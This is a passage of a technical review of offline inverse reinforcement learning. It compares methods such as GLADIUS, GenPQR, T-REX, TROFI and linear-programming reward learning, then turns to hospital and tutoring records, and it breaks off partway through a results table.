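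GLADIUS also had an advantage, because it knew the replacement cost, which the first two methods had to estimate. Replacements make up about 43% of the steps in the evaluation data for 1,000 buses, so GLADIUS had almost no error on a large part of the test. On maintenance alone, GLADIUS did worse than Rust's method with 50 buses, where the average error in the detailed results works out at about 6% for GLADIUS and 3.5% for Rust's method. With 1,000 buses GLADIUS did better, at about 0.5% against 1.2%.

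The huge errors for IQ-Learn are also less informative than they look, because IQ-Learn was not given the replacement cost and relies on its penalty to choose among shaped rewards. An analyst could apply the three steps above to the policy it learned and get a reward with the right replacement cost. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the table how much GLADIUS benefits from its training and how much from knowing the reference reward.

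A harder test added irrelevant variables with about 20 possible values each, without marking them as irrelevant. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.2% with two extra variables to 6.1% with 20 and 11.4% with 100. Methods that count transitions can't be used at that size. This test is the strongest evidence for GLADIUS, since someone with a real log rarely knows which measurements matter.

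GLADIUS is still weak on rare actions. With 50 buses, the evaluation data contain no case of the manager keeping an engine at mileage 10. GLADIUS estimated the cost of doing so at 13.7 instead of the true 10, while the two methods with the correct formula were within 5% of the true value. Early mistakes in a taught agent's log are often similarly rare.

Kang and colleagues expected cloning to do better than GLADIUS when the only aim is to copy behaviour, because cloning minimises one fewer loss. The two methods performed nearly equally on the three small tasks that Garg and colleagues used. GLADIUS was slightly ahead on LunarLander with one or three demonstrations and slightly behind with seven or more, and both matched the expert on CartPole. The differences between the methods were much smaller than the variation between episodes.

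### One classification and a few regressions

GenPQR, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), recovers the same reward with standard tools and no alternating updates. It also allows a more general kind of reference. The analyst chooses a reference policy μ and states its average reward in every state:

Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s), with the sum running over all actions a

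If μ always takes one action, this is the reference-action assumption. If μ chooses uniformly, it fixes the average reward across actions. GenPQR then proceeds as follows:

1. Train a classifier to predict the logged action from the state. Its output gives log π(a|s).
2. Treat log π(a|s) − g(s) as a reward, and estimate the Q-function of an agent that follows μ after its first action. Each round is an ordinary regression, which predicts this reward plus γ times the previous round's Q-value at the next state, averaged over μ.
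3. Compute r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − (the average of Q(s,·) over μ) + g(s).

When moving is the robot's reference action, step 2 gives −11.70 for moving at the dock and −10.70 for staying there. The reward for staying is therefore again −10.70 + 11.70 = 1.

The regressions avoid the double-sampling bias because the next state's value comes from the previous round and stays fixed during the fit. The variance remains in the loss, but changing the network's weights can't reduce it. However, the function class has to represent every round's target reasonably well, whereas GLADIUS only needs it to represent the final Q-function.

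The error bound shows how mistakes in the two stages affect the reward. With all errors measured as root mean squares over the log,

reward error ≤ √C₁ × [error in Q + (1 + γ√(C₁C₂C₃)/(1 − γ)) × error in log π]

The three coverage constants are the largest values of the following ratios. The last column gives them for a soft-optimal robot that starts on the floor, with moving as the reference action:

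| Constant | Ratio | When it is large | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Reference policy's probability of an action to the logged policy's | The logged agent rarely takes a reference action | 6.4 |
| C₂ | Time the reference policy would spend in a state in the long run to the state's share of the log | Always following the reference leads somewhere the log seldom covers | 1.7 |
| C₃ | Frequency of a state among the log's next states to its long-run share under the reference policy | The logged agent goes where the reference policy seldom would | 1.6 |

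For the robot, the bound multiplies an error in Q by 2.5 and an error in log π by about 98. The actual error may be far smaller, but the factor of 98 is why the classifier has to be accurate. The error in log π is hard to control when some actions are very rare, because a small error in a small probability is a large error in its logarithm.

The constants can also be infinite in easy problems. If a manager replaced the engine every period, the mileage would always be 1, but the logged buses reach other mileages, so C₃ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The three-step proof still applies, so recovery can still be possible when a constant is infinite.

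The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that estimates the reference action's value using only the steps where the agent took that action. With 200 trajectories and a rare reference action, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60. With 2,500 trajectories and a common reference action, the errors were close, at 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. Increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 reduced the number of steps where the agent took the reference action from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error then rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. All the experiments used one simulated environment with deterministic transitions, and none compared GenPQR with GLADIUS.

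A second dataset can replace the reference action. In another test with 20 actions, the main log had no rewards, but a separate sample recorded states and outcomes without actions. Regressing outcomes on states gives the average reward under the logged policy, so the analyst can use that policy as μ. With 5,000 trajectories in the second sample, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with a reference action.

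### Looking for a reference action in a feedback log

The usual candidate for the reference action is doing nothing. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) suggests that an analyst may reasonably give an outside option, such as not buying, an immediate reward of zero. An agent taught by a person may have no such option. In INFORM's maze, every action is a move. The analyst could assign zero reward to any move that doesn't reach the goal, but this requires already knowing the goal, which the method is supposed to discover. In Pusher, the arm could keep still, but if the reward depends on the cylinder's distance from the target, the reward for keeping still varies with that distance.

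The stored ratings don't provide g(s) either, because g(s) has to be the reward for a single step, and TAMER assumes that a person considers later consequences when giving a rating.

Doing nothing can also be the wrong choice when it is available. For the cleaning robot, it means staying put. An analyst who sets its reward to zero in both states makes a mistake at the dock, where staying is exactly what the owner wants. The three steps then give:

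| State and action | True reward | Reward recovered with "staying is worth 0" |
|---|---|---|
| floor, stay | 0 | 0 |
| floor, move | 0 | 9 |
| dock, stay | 1 | 0 |
| dock, move | 0 | −10 |

This reward fits the log perfectly, so we can't detect the error from the fit. But if someone locks the dock from outside, the robot earns 9 for every failed attempt to get in, so it pushes at the door forever. It would have no reason to do this under the true reward.

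If the assumed reference reward is too high by δ(s), the recovered reward differs from the true one by the potential-shaping term c(s) − γE[c(s′)], where c is the discounted total of δ that an agent would collect by always taking the reference action. If δ is the same in every state, this adds δ to every reward, which can change the best policy only if the task has an end. Errors that differ between states are more harmful, and they can accumulate when γ is near 1. In the robot example, an error of −1 at the dock became a potential of −10.

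Some questions can be answered without a reference action. GenPQR's analysis shows that using log π(a|s) as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the original environment, because shaping changes both values by the same amount. This still holds when a known bonus for some action is added, because two rewards related by shaping remain so when the same bonus is added to both. Kang and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that predictions about new conditions are impossible without removing the ambiguity. The reference value matters when the analyst changes where actions lead, as in INFORM's wall test, changes γ, or wants to interpret the numbers as the teacher's preferences.

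A nonzero reference reward must also be in the right units. Rewards can be inferred from choices only relative to the size of the random shocks, so to use a replacement cost in dollars, the analyst must know how many dollars one unit of reward is worth.

### A policy that changed while the log grew

GLADIUS and GenPQR both assume that one soft-optimal policy produced the log. A learner's log breaks this assumption, and neither method would detect this, because any policy that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. Suppose the robot first acts at random, later follows the soft-optimal policy above, and visits each state as often in the first period as in the second. If we pool the visits and correctly set the reward for moving to 0, the estimated reward for staying at the dock is 0.44 instead of 1.

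As with the earlier methods, it would help to fit some parts on the late runs and others on the whole history. The late runs would provide the data for the likelihood or the classifier. The whole history would provide the data for the auxiliary regression and the loss on reference actions in GLADIUS, and for the regressions in step 2 of GenPQR. The early runs may be especially useful because they could contain most of the reference actions.

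A TAMER agent's late policy is greedy, however, so it may never take the reference action in some states. The action's estimated probability is then zero, and the logarithm is infinite. GenPQR avoids this by imposing a minimum probability, but for a greedy agent the analyst's choice of minimum determines the estimated reward. If the robot always leaves the floor and always stays at the dock, a minimum of 1% gives a reward of 2.4 for staying at the dock, and a minimum of 0.1% gives 3.6.

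## TROFI and linear programming: human comparisons of stored trajectories

The methods described so far treat at least part of the log as good behaviour. If a taught agent never became competent, its log contains nothing worth imitating, but its teacher can still watch the recordings and say which runs were better. This takes more of the teacher's time but needs no further access to the environment. The comparisons can also include information that INFORM's success tags leave out. In the earlier rug example, the owner could rank runs that go around the rug above runs that cross it.

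### From a ranking to a reward

Most methods of this kind use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B as

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

where R is the total reward along a trajectory. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, which approaches 100% as R(A) rises above R(B). Training adjusts the reward to make the person's actual answers as likely as possible.

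Suppose a reward model for the cleaning robot starts with arbitrary values of 0.2 for the floor and 0.1 for the dock. Run A is (floor, dock, dock) and run B is (floor, floor, dock), so their totals are 0.4 and 0.5, and the model predicts a 47.5% chance that the owner prefers A. The owner does prefer A. One step of gradient descent on −log P, with a step size of 1, changes each place's value by 0.525 (the gap between 47.5% and 100%) times the number of visits to it in A minus the number in B. The dock rises to 0.625 and the floor falls to −0.325. The totals are now 0.925 for A and −0.025 for B, which raises the predicted chance that the owner prefers A to 72%.

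*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) applied this model to ranked trajectories in a method called T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation). A neural network learns a reward for each state from pairs of short snippets, assuming that the snippet from the higher-ranked trajectory is better. This assumption is sometimes wrong, but it allows a dozen ranked trajectories to provide thousands of training pairs.

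A policy that imitates the log can't do much better than the best logged run, but a policy that maximises a learned reward can. Suppose three stored runs of the cleaning robot start on the floor, last ten steps, and spend one, three and five of those steps at the dock. A ranking that favours more time at the dock implies that the dock is worth more than the floor, so the best policy goes there at once and spends nine steps there. This policy combines logged states in a new way, which is less risky than extrapolating to new states. If a running robot never exceeded one metre per second in the log, the ranking shows only that faster was better up to that speed, and the learned reward may be wrong at three metres per second.

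The guess was often good. For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues supplied 12 runs saved at different stages of an agent's training, then trained a new agent in the game using the learned reward. In the best of three attempts, the new agent beat the best supplied run in seven games and more than doubled its score in four, including Breakout, where the score rose from 32 to 221. The exception was Hero, where the new agent scored 0 and the best supplied run scored 13,235.

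An agent can score highly even when its learned reward is inaccurate. In Q*bert, the new agent scored 32,346, compared with 800, although the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. The agent had learned to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the supplied runs.

In most of these tests, Brown and colleagues ranked the runs by their true scores. When workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared videos of the runs instead, their majority answers were right 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. Agents trained using these answers still outperformed the original agent in five of the eight games.

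### TROFI: ranking, labelling and offline training

T-REX learns its reward offline but needs live practice to learn a policy. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, removed the live practice. Most of them work at the video game company Electronic Arts, and they point out that studios hold large logs from players of very different skill, with no reward attached. TROFI (Trajectory-Ranked Offline Inverse reinforcement learning) has four steps:

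1. Rank some of the stored trajectories.
2. Fit a reward to the ranking with T-REX.
3. Use this reward to label every transition in the log, including those from unranked runs.
4. Train a policy on the labelled log with an offline method called TD3+BC.

TD3+BC looks for the policy π that maximises the average over the log of

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the logged action. The first term favours actions with high Q-values, and the second keeps the policy close to the log. The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of Q, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

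Sestini and colleagues tested TROFI on D4RL's logs for Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker. These are average scores over the three robots, on a scale where 100 is roughly an expert's score:

| Log | Cloning | Constant reward | Random rewards | TROFI | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 26 | 38 | 37 | 71 | 64 |
| Medium-replay | 21 | 27 | 11 | 61 | 62 |
| Medium-expert | 56 | 40 | 30 | 101 | 99 |
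| Expert | 91 | 40 | 22 | 106 | 106 |

The ranked reward worked about as well as the true one, even on the medium-replay logs, which contain a learner's early failures. Over all 12 logs, TROFI's scores total 1,017, compared with 992 for the true reward. However, Sestini and colleagues used preliminary experiments to choose how many runs to rank for each log. In their detailed results, ranking the same share of runs for every log (5%, 10%, 50% or all) gives totals between 960 and 987, so the small advantage over the true reward disappears. Ranking only 5% of the runs, which for Hopper can mean ten runs, still gives a total of 963.

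The cloning scores look too low. Cloning scored 56 on Walker's expert log, although a policy that copies an expert should perform almost as well as the expert. As with IQ-Learn, a better-tuned baseline would probably narrow the gap on some logs.

The rankings in these experiments came from the true rewards stored in D4RL, not from people, so they were perfect. Sestini and colleagues separately imitated human error by moving 20% of the trajectories to the wrong place in the ranking, and the score on Half-Cheetah's medium-expert dataset fell only from 92.5 to 90.0. People's mistakes may be less random. For example, a person might consistently prefer a robot that moves smoothly to one that moves fast.

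They also tested TROFI in a 3D city game, where the agent has to take a lift to a roof, cross a bridge and shoot through a wall to find its goal. The log held 200,000 transitions from the memory of an agent that had trained on a hand-written reward. TROFI scored 34.5, compared with 34.4 for the true reward and 33.8 for cloning. But a constant reward scored 33.1, so the scores are weak evidence of the quality of TROFI's reward.

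On Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand, TROFI scored a total of 128, compared with 707 for behavior cloning. Training with the true reward gave a total of 124, while replacing TD3+BC with another offline method raised TROFI's total to 588. The main problem was therefore the policy training rather than the reward.

### Why a learned reward can beat the true one

On two logs, Half-Cheetah medium and Hopper medium, TROFI clearly outscored the true reward. To find out why, Sestini and colleagues measured how closely each fitted Q-function correlated with the discounted rewards that came later in the log. On Half-Cheetah medium, the correlation was 0.56 when the Q-function was fitted with TROFI's reward and 0.14 with the true reward. On Walker medium, where the true reward gave the better policy, the correlation was 0.45 with TROFI's reward and 0.53 with the true reward.

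The TROFI paper concludes that some rewards are easier to learn from. An offline agent can't correct a bad Q-function by trying actions in the environment, so it benefits more than an online agent from a reward whose long-run totals are easy to predict. As evidence, the paper reports that rescaling the true reward on Half-Cheetah medium to resemble TROFI's improved the resulting policy. Rescaling a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the improvement must have come from easier training.

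This explanation is based on only four logs. Even the more accurate Q-functions gave poor estimates for actions outside the log. In an expert's states, they gave the expert's action a higher value than a randomly chosen one at most 26% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A reward that trains a better policy than the true reward is not a more accurate description of what a person wanted. Sestini and colleagues' results show that policy scores depend on how well a reward suits the training algorithm as well as how well it matches the goal.

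### Good scores from meaningless rewards

An offline algorithm may hardly need the reward at all. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, took logs from D4RL and replaced every reward with zero or with the log's average reward. They then trained policies with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an offline method that copies logged actions but gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected:

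| Log | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 |
| Half-Cheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 |
| Larger maze | 135 | 31 | 35 |
| Merging traffic, random control | 160 | 85 | 86 |

On the Hopper and Half-Cheetah logs in the table, training with a reward that had no information about the task worked nearly as well as training with the true reward, or better. Shin and colleagues prove that AWR becomes behaviour cloning when all rewards are zero, because no action does better than expected. The average reward probably helps on Hopper because a run ends when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward rewards the robot for staying upright, which is most of the task.

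Shin and colleagues conclude that training on a log of expert behaviour requires no learned reward, because a trivial reward often leads to expert performance. Their Half-Cheetah scores don't support this. An expert scores about 12,000 on that robot, and by that standard all three policies trained on the expert log failed equally. The medium-replay logs provide better evidence.

The effect also depends on the algorithm. With TD3+BC, a constant reward scored far below the true reward on most of Sestini and colleagues' logs, including the expert ones. If the constant is close to zero, this may be because TD3+BC divides Q by its average size, which magnifies small random errors when all the Q-values should be near zero. But even random rewards scored 49 on Hopper's medium log, compared with 59 for the true reward.

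A good policy is therefore evidence of a recovered reward only if the same algorithm does much worse on the same log without that reward. Zeng and colleagues didn't run this check when they used the reward from Offline ML-IRL to label a medium-replay log and train a new policy, and Tarakli and Di Nuovo didn't run it in INFORM's wall test.

The test is more informative if the log contains no single behaviour worth copying. In the maze logs, a ball travels between randomly chosen points, so a policy cloned from them doesn't take the ball to any particular goal. Shin and colleagues recommend logs like these, or logs of random behaviour, for testing learned rewards.

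They also designed tasks that the log never shows. One log held 1,000 random runs of a cart with a pole attached, each lasting 200 steps. The new policies learned from comparisons to balance the pole or spin it in a chosen direction:

| Behaviour | Average steps in the log | Average steps after training |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning it anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

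The three policies came from the same log, so only the comparisons can explain why they differ. Their differences are much stronger evidence that a reward reflects a person's goal than a high score on a standard running task.

### Choosing which runs to compare

A person can judge only a small fraction of the possible pairs of snippets in a log. In OPRL (Offline Preference-based Reward Learning), Shin and colleagues therefore train several reward networks and ask a person to compare the pairs on which the networks disagree most. If a fraction p of the networks scores snippet A higher, the disagreement is p(1 − p). With five networks, this is 0.24 for a split of three to two and 0 when all five agree.

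After 15 comparisons in the larger maze, this strategy reached 86% of the true reward's performance, compared with 72% for randomly chosen pairs. In the traffic task, random pairs did better. These answers were simulated, but OPRL also includes a small test with people. All six participants taught the ball to circle an open maze anticlockwise, although no logged run completed a circle. In the larger maze, the best version trained on human answers scored 123, compared with 135 for the true reward.

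Sometimes the log contains no pair of runs whose comparison would reveal an important preference. If every stored run crosses the rug, for example, no comparison can show that the owner would rather the robot went around it. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask people to compare simulated runs. Their method, Sim-OPRL, fits a model of the environment to the log and finds the best policies under each reward consistent with the answers so far. It then picks the two policies whose comparison is most uncertain, runs both in the model and shows the person the results.

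When the person compares logged runs, Pace and colleagues' error bound has one term for errors in the environment model and another for errors in the reward. The reward term shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, but it is multiplied by a constant that is large when the log covers the best policy's rewards poorly. Comparing simulated runs instead removes that constant. The term for the environment model stays the same, so the log still has to include data on where the best policy's actions lead. In the rug example, it would need to contain at least some movement through the space around the rug. To limit errors from gaps in the log, Pace and colleagues keep the simulated policies away from places where the model is uncertain.

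### Rewards from linear constraints

The Bradley-Terry model assumes a particular pattern of human error, as the soft-optimal model does for behaviour. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses linear constraints to describe the acceptable rewards, without making either assumption. Standard software can handle these constraints efficiently.

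A policy is optimal for a reward r if some function v of the state satisfies two conditions:

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state and action

(1 − γ)E[v(s₀)] = Σ d(s,a)r(s,a), with the sum running over all states and actions

Here d is the policy's occupancy. The first condition means that no policy can collect more reward than v, and the second means that this policy collects v. For a given expert and environment, both conditions are linear in r and v. For a discounted task, the rewards that satisfy both conditions form the feasible set.

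The log provides only estimates of the occupancy and the transitions, so the method relaxes the conditions. It allows a gap of up to ε_g between the two sides of the equation and adds a term to account for errors in the estimated transitions. A larger tolerance keeps more rewards in the set but weakens the guarantee about how good the expert is under them. The method sets the reward to zero for every action the expert never took.

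Absurd rewards can pass the test under that convention. Suppose the cleaning robot's expert always moves to the dock and stays there, with γ = 0.9. A reward of −1 for staying at the dock and 0 for everything else passes, with v(dock) = −10 and v(floor) = −9, because the log contains no better alternative. The all-zero reward also passes.

Kim and colleagues choose a useful reward from the set by maximising the difference between the expert's average reward and that of a poor policy, such as one that acts at random. For the robot, with rewards between −1 and 1, the program correctly gives 1 for staying at the dock. It gives −1 for moving off the floor because a random robot does this more often than the expert. The early runs of a taught agent could serve as the poor policy, but the sizes of the resulting rewards would mean little.

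Human comparisons add one constraint each:

R(worse run) − R(better run) ≤ ε_r

where R is now the discounted total. A positive ε_r tolerates some contradictory answers, while a negative one requires the preferred run to win by a margin. Kim and colleagues also allow a person to say how much better a run is, which sets a different margin for each pair.

### How much the linear program guarantees

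With N expert runs of H steps each, the guarantee says that under any reward in the estimated set, the expert's average reward is at most ε below that of any competing policy, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, where

ε = ε_g + (1 + B)γᴴ + (1 − γᴴ)√(2 ln(1/δ)/N) + B(1 − γᴴ)√(2SA ln(2/δ)/N)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions. B limits the comparison to policies that visit each state-action pair at most B times as often as the expert does. If the expert spends 0.1% of its time on some pair, B may have to be 1,000 to include every policy that uses only the expert's state-action pairs. The guarantee is therefore weak wherever the expert rarely goes, and it can't cover policies that use actions missing from the log, as the dock example shows.

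The second term comes from the finite length of the runs, so recording more runs doesn't reduce it. Kim and colleagues used γ = 0.95, H = 20 and B = 100 in their experiments, which makes this term about 36. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no policy can beat another by more than 2, and a bound this large guarantees nothing. Runs of about 135 steps would reduce the term to 0.1, but with 10 states and two actions, reducing the last term to 0.1 would still take about 120 million runs. For INFORM's 30-step maze runs at γ = 0.99, the second term is at least 1.48 whatever the value of B.

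The method worked better in practice than expected from these numbers. On random problems with 10 states, its rewards led to policies closer to the best one than the rewards from Zeng and colleagues' maximum-likelihood method did, and adding comparisons helped further. However, the linear program's input also identified which runs came from a random policy, and the other method didn't have this useful information.

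Kim and colleagues state that, after n comparisons, a new answer will violate the fitted constraint with probability at most √(ln(1/δ)/2n). With 1,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, this is about 4%. However, the proof holds only for a reward fixed before the comparisons are collected, and the method fits the reward to them. A valid bound would have to be larger, especially when the reward has many free values and comparisons are few.

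### A case where maximum likelihood fails

Kim and colleagues also give an example in which the Bradley-Terry model picks the wrong action. The example has one state and three actions, and a person who never makes a mistake prefers action 3 to action 2 and action 2 to action 1. Nearly all the comparisons are between actions 1 and 2, a few are between 2 and 3, and none are between 1 and 3. The three rewards must add up to zero, and their squares must add up to at most 1, a kind of limit that theoretical guarantees for maximum likelihood often require.

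Suppose 98% of the comparisons are between actions 1 and 2 and the other 2% are between actions 2 and 3. The most likely rewards are then about −0.73, 0.68 and 0.05, so action 2 looks best even though the person chose action 3 every time the two were compared. Under the model, people make mistakes when rewards are close, so a long series of consistent answers is most likely when the rewards for actions 1 and 2 are as far apart as the limit allows. Ranking action 3 above action 2 would require bringing those two rewards closer together. A cautious version of the method, which lowers the estimates for actions with little data, also wrongly favors action 2 because action 3 has the least data.

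The linear program needs only one comparison between actions 2 and 3 to rank them correctly, as long as it requires a small margin between their rewards. But it is more vulnerable to a single wrong answer than maximum likelihood, which would outweigh that answer with correct ones. Maximum likelihood's failure also depends on the limit on the rewards. Without that limit, the likelihood would keep rising as all the gaps between rewards widened, so the rewards would be in the right order but their sizes would be arbitrary. TROFI's simulated rankings never contradict the true reward, so the sizes of its rewards are similarly unreliable.

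A teacher reviewing a learner's log could easily create this imbalance. The log contains many poor runs and few excellent ones, so a randomly chosen pair would rarely include two excellent runs.

### Improvement as evidence

A learning agent's later runs are usually better than its earlier ones, so the order of runs in its log can serve as a ranking. Brown and colleagues tested this by giving T-REX a simulated robot's runs ranked by when the agent produced them, with no scores or human judgements. On most tasks, the resulting policies were about as good as those learned from true rankings.

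This is probably the easiest method to apply to a TAMER agent's log, since it assumes only that later behaviour tends to be better. But a TAMER agent may stop improving early. If it learns for 20 episodes and then stays at the same level for another 80, both episodes come from the flat period in 64% of all pairs, and their order is arbitrary. About a third of the training labels could be wrong, whereas T-REX still worked with about 15% wrong labels in a test on Hopper. Comparing only early episodes with late ones would avoid most of this problem.

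Other methods use more detailed assumptions to extract more from each change. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that the learner steadily improves a soft-optimal policy. In this framework, the next policy π₂ is proportional to exp Q₁(s,a), where Q₁ is the Q-function of an agent that keeps following the current policy π₁. The soft Bellman equation then gives

r(s,a) = log π₂(a|s) + γE[D(s′)] + potential shaping

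where D(s′) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π₁ and π₂ in the next state, a measure of how much the policy changed there. Once the learner stops changing, D is zero and only the familiar log π(a|s) remains.

Suppose the cleaning robot starts by acting at random. After one improvement of this kind, it moves off the floor 61% of the time and stays at the dock 81% of the time. If an analyst knows that moving earns 0 but mistakes this policy for the final one, they would infer rewards of 0.90 for staying at the dock and 0.10 for staying on the floor. Including D gives the correct values of 1 and 0, so the analyst can find the goal before the learner has mastered the task. Jacq and colleagues report that an observer trained on the recovered reward can outperform the learner it watched. But watching a learner doesn't remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, so the analyst still needs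 to know the reward for moving.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* drops the assumption of steady improvement, since people and many algorithms sometimes get worse as they learn. Its method, LOGEL, assumes that the learner changes its policy parameters θ in the direction that most increases its discounted reward:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αₜGₜω

The reward is a sum of known features weighted by ω. The step size is αₜ, and Gₜ describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the discounted total of each feature. If the analyst knows everything except ω, they can find it by ordinary least squares. With trajectories alone, LOGEL clones each successive policy to estimate θ, then alternates between estimating the step sizes and the weights.

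In a gridworld with five types of area, LOGEL recovered the reward weights from four different learning algorithms, including some that don't follow the gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on one of the four and needed more learning steps on two others. LOGEL also found a useful reward for Hopper, where theirs failed, but it used only learning steps 10 to 20 because the earlier ones were too noisy.

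A TAMER agent meets neither method's assumptions. It acts greedily, ignores later rewards, and changes its policy in response to a person's key presses instead of following the gradient of a discounted total. LOGEL also needs several trajectories from each version of the policy, but a TAMER agent can change after every rating and leave only a few steps from each version. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* addresses a similar shortage of data with a variant of cloning, but it relies on small policy changes, and a single key press can reverse a TAMER agent's choice.

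An analyst who knows that TAMER produced the log can infer some of the teacher's disapproval from these abrupt reversals, even if nobody saved the ratings. If the agent stores a separate prediction for each state and action, a rating changes only the predictions for actions the agent has recently taken. So, except when predictions tie, the agent abandons an action in a given state only after a rating has lowered that action's prediction. Approval is harder to detect, because an agent that receives it keeps doing what it was already doing.

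## Hospital and classroom records

In most of the experiments so far, researchers could run the finished policy in a simulator to see how well it did. A hospital can't rerun a patient's treatment under a different policy, and testing a reward by letting an untried policy treat people would be dangerous. Researchers who work with hospital records therefore have to judge a method mainly by how well it explains decisions that people have already made.

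### Treatment and tutoring records

In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) applies a series of methods to hospital and classroom records. Apprenticeship learning means learning a policy from demonstrations, often by inferring a reward.

The clinical records come from two US hospital systems, Christiana Care (CCHS) and the Mayo Clinic, and from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays. CCHS has 1,863 visits with septic shock (a life-threatening drop in blood pressure caused by infection), Mayo has 2,555 and MIMIC-III has 4,094, and each source has an equal number of visits without it. Each state consists of 14 measurements, such as heart rate and lactate. About 80% of the values are missing from the CCHS and Mayo records and 50% from MIMIC-III, because staff take different measurements at different times. Islam fills each gap with the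 last recorded value or, if there is none, the average.

The classroom records come from 221 students who used a program that teaches probability. On 10 of its 12 problems, students chose to solve the problem alone, work on it with the tutor or read a worked solution. The 89 students who finished in the top third or moved up from the bottom third serve as the experts.

### Several goals in one log

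The methods build on energy-based distribution matching (EDM), which Jarrett and colleagues introduced in 2020. EDM learns a score f(s,a) and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp f(s,a). It minimises the behaviour-cloning loss plus a second loss, which makes the logged states likely under

ρ(s) ∝ Σ exp f(s,a), with the sum running over all actions a

EDM's second loss is meant to match the states the policy would visit, without running it. But adding any function of the state to f changes ρ without changing the policy. A flexible network can therefore satisfy this loss without changing its actions, which makes EDM another form of cloning with a regulariser, and it doesn't output a reward function.

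EM-EDM allows for people with different goals. It assumes that the log mixes several policies and alternates between two steps:

1. For each trajectory, compute the probability that each policy produced it.
2. Refit each policy with EDM on the trajectories that probably belong to it.

Suppose students following one policy solve problems alone 80% of the time, those following another do so 30% of the time, and the two policies are equally common. A student solves three of four problems alone. The likelihoods are 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.102 and 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.019, so there is an 84% probability that the student follows the first policy. On an earlier set of 53 successful students, EM-EDM predicted 80% of choices correctly, compared with 74% for EDM.

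A person's goal can also change partway through. A student might begin with worked solutions and switch to solving problems alone, and a single policy would average the two phases. THEMES, which Xi Yang developed with Islam and others, looks for such changes in four steps:

1. Slide a short window along each trajectory and group similar stretches of states, taking account of the time between measurements. In the tutoring data, this gives six types of situation.
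2. Run EM-EDM on the resulting segments, which gives three policies for the tutoring data.
3. Treat the types of situation as states and the policies as actions, and infer a reward for each combination.
4. Use this reward to adjust where the segments begin and end, then repeat.

Step 3 is hierarchical because a higher-level policy chooses which lower-level policy to use. In the INFORM papers, "high-level" means far-sighted, which is a different property, since a policy over sub-policies can be myopic. The inferred reward in THEMES mainly helps to place the boundaries, and Islam acknowledges that there is little interpretation of the changing goals in the study.

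EM-EDM could be useful for the log of an agent taught by human feedback, because it might separate the clumsy early runs from the competent late ones without data on when the agent improved. However, it would attribute the two groups of runs to two agents with different goals, even though the teacher had only one goal.

### Learning from poor decisions

HALIDE extends THEMES to people with worse outcomes. It weights each person's decisions by 1/(1 + exp(−αz)), where z is how many standard deviations their outcome was above the mean. With α = 1, the decisions of a student one standard deviation above the mean count 2.7 times as much as those of a student one below.

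In tests on later semesters, THEMES trained only on successful students had an F1 score of 0.74 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Adding the other students without weights lowered it to 0.72, while adding them with weights raised it to 0.78. Weighted data gave a similar benefit on MIMIC-III, but at CCHS, adding poor demonstrations lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.63 even with weights.

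A good outcome can follow some bad decisions, so CCHAL, the last method in the series, divides the credit for an outcome among the steps, giving similar decisions similar credit. It then gives more weight to situations where people with good outcomes acted differently from people with bad ones. Finally, it fits a reward with the Bradley-Terry model, treating each successful trajectory as preferable to each failed one.

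Clinicians may treat patients more aggressively because they look sicker, and sicker patients do worse, so a difference in treatment may not be the cause of a difference in outcome. CCHAL reduces this problem by comparing patients with the same initial level of risk, but it can't adjust for factors missing from the record. One criterion for septic shock is that staff gave a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, so a method that learns by contrasting shock and non-shock patients could learn to treat the drug itself as bad.

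### How well the methods predict decisions

The table shows each method's AUC for predicting held-out decisions, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. GP+DQN spreads each outcome over the steps and then uses ordinary reinforcement learning. AHIRL and MIL are earlier methods that divide trajectories into segments.

| Method | CCHS | Mayo | MIMIC-III | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
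| Cloning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GP+DQN | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
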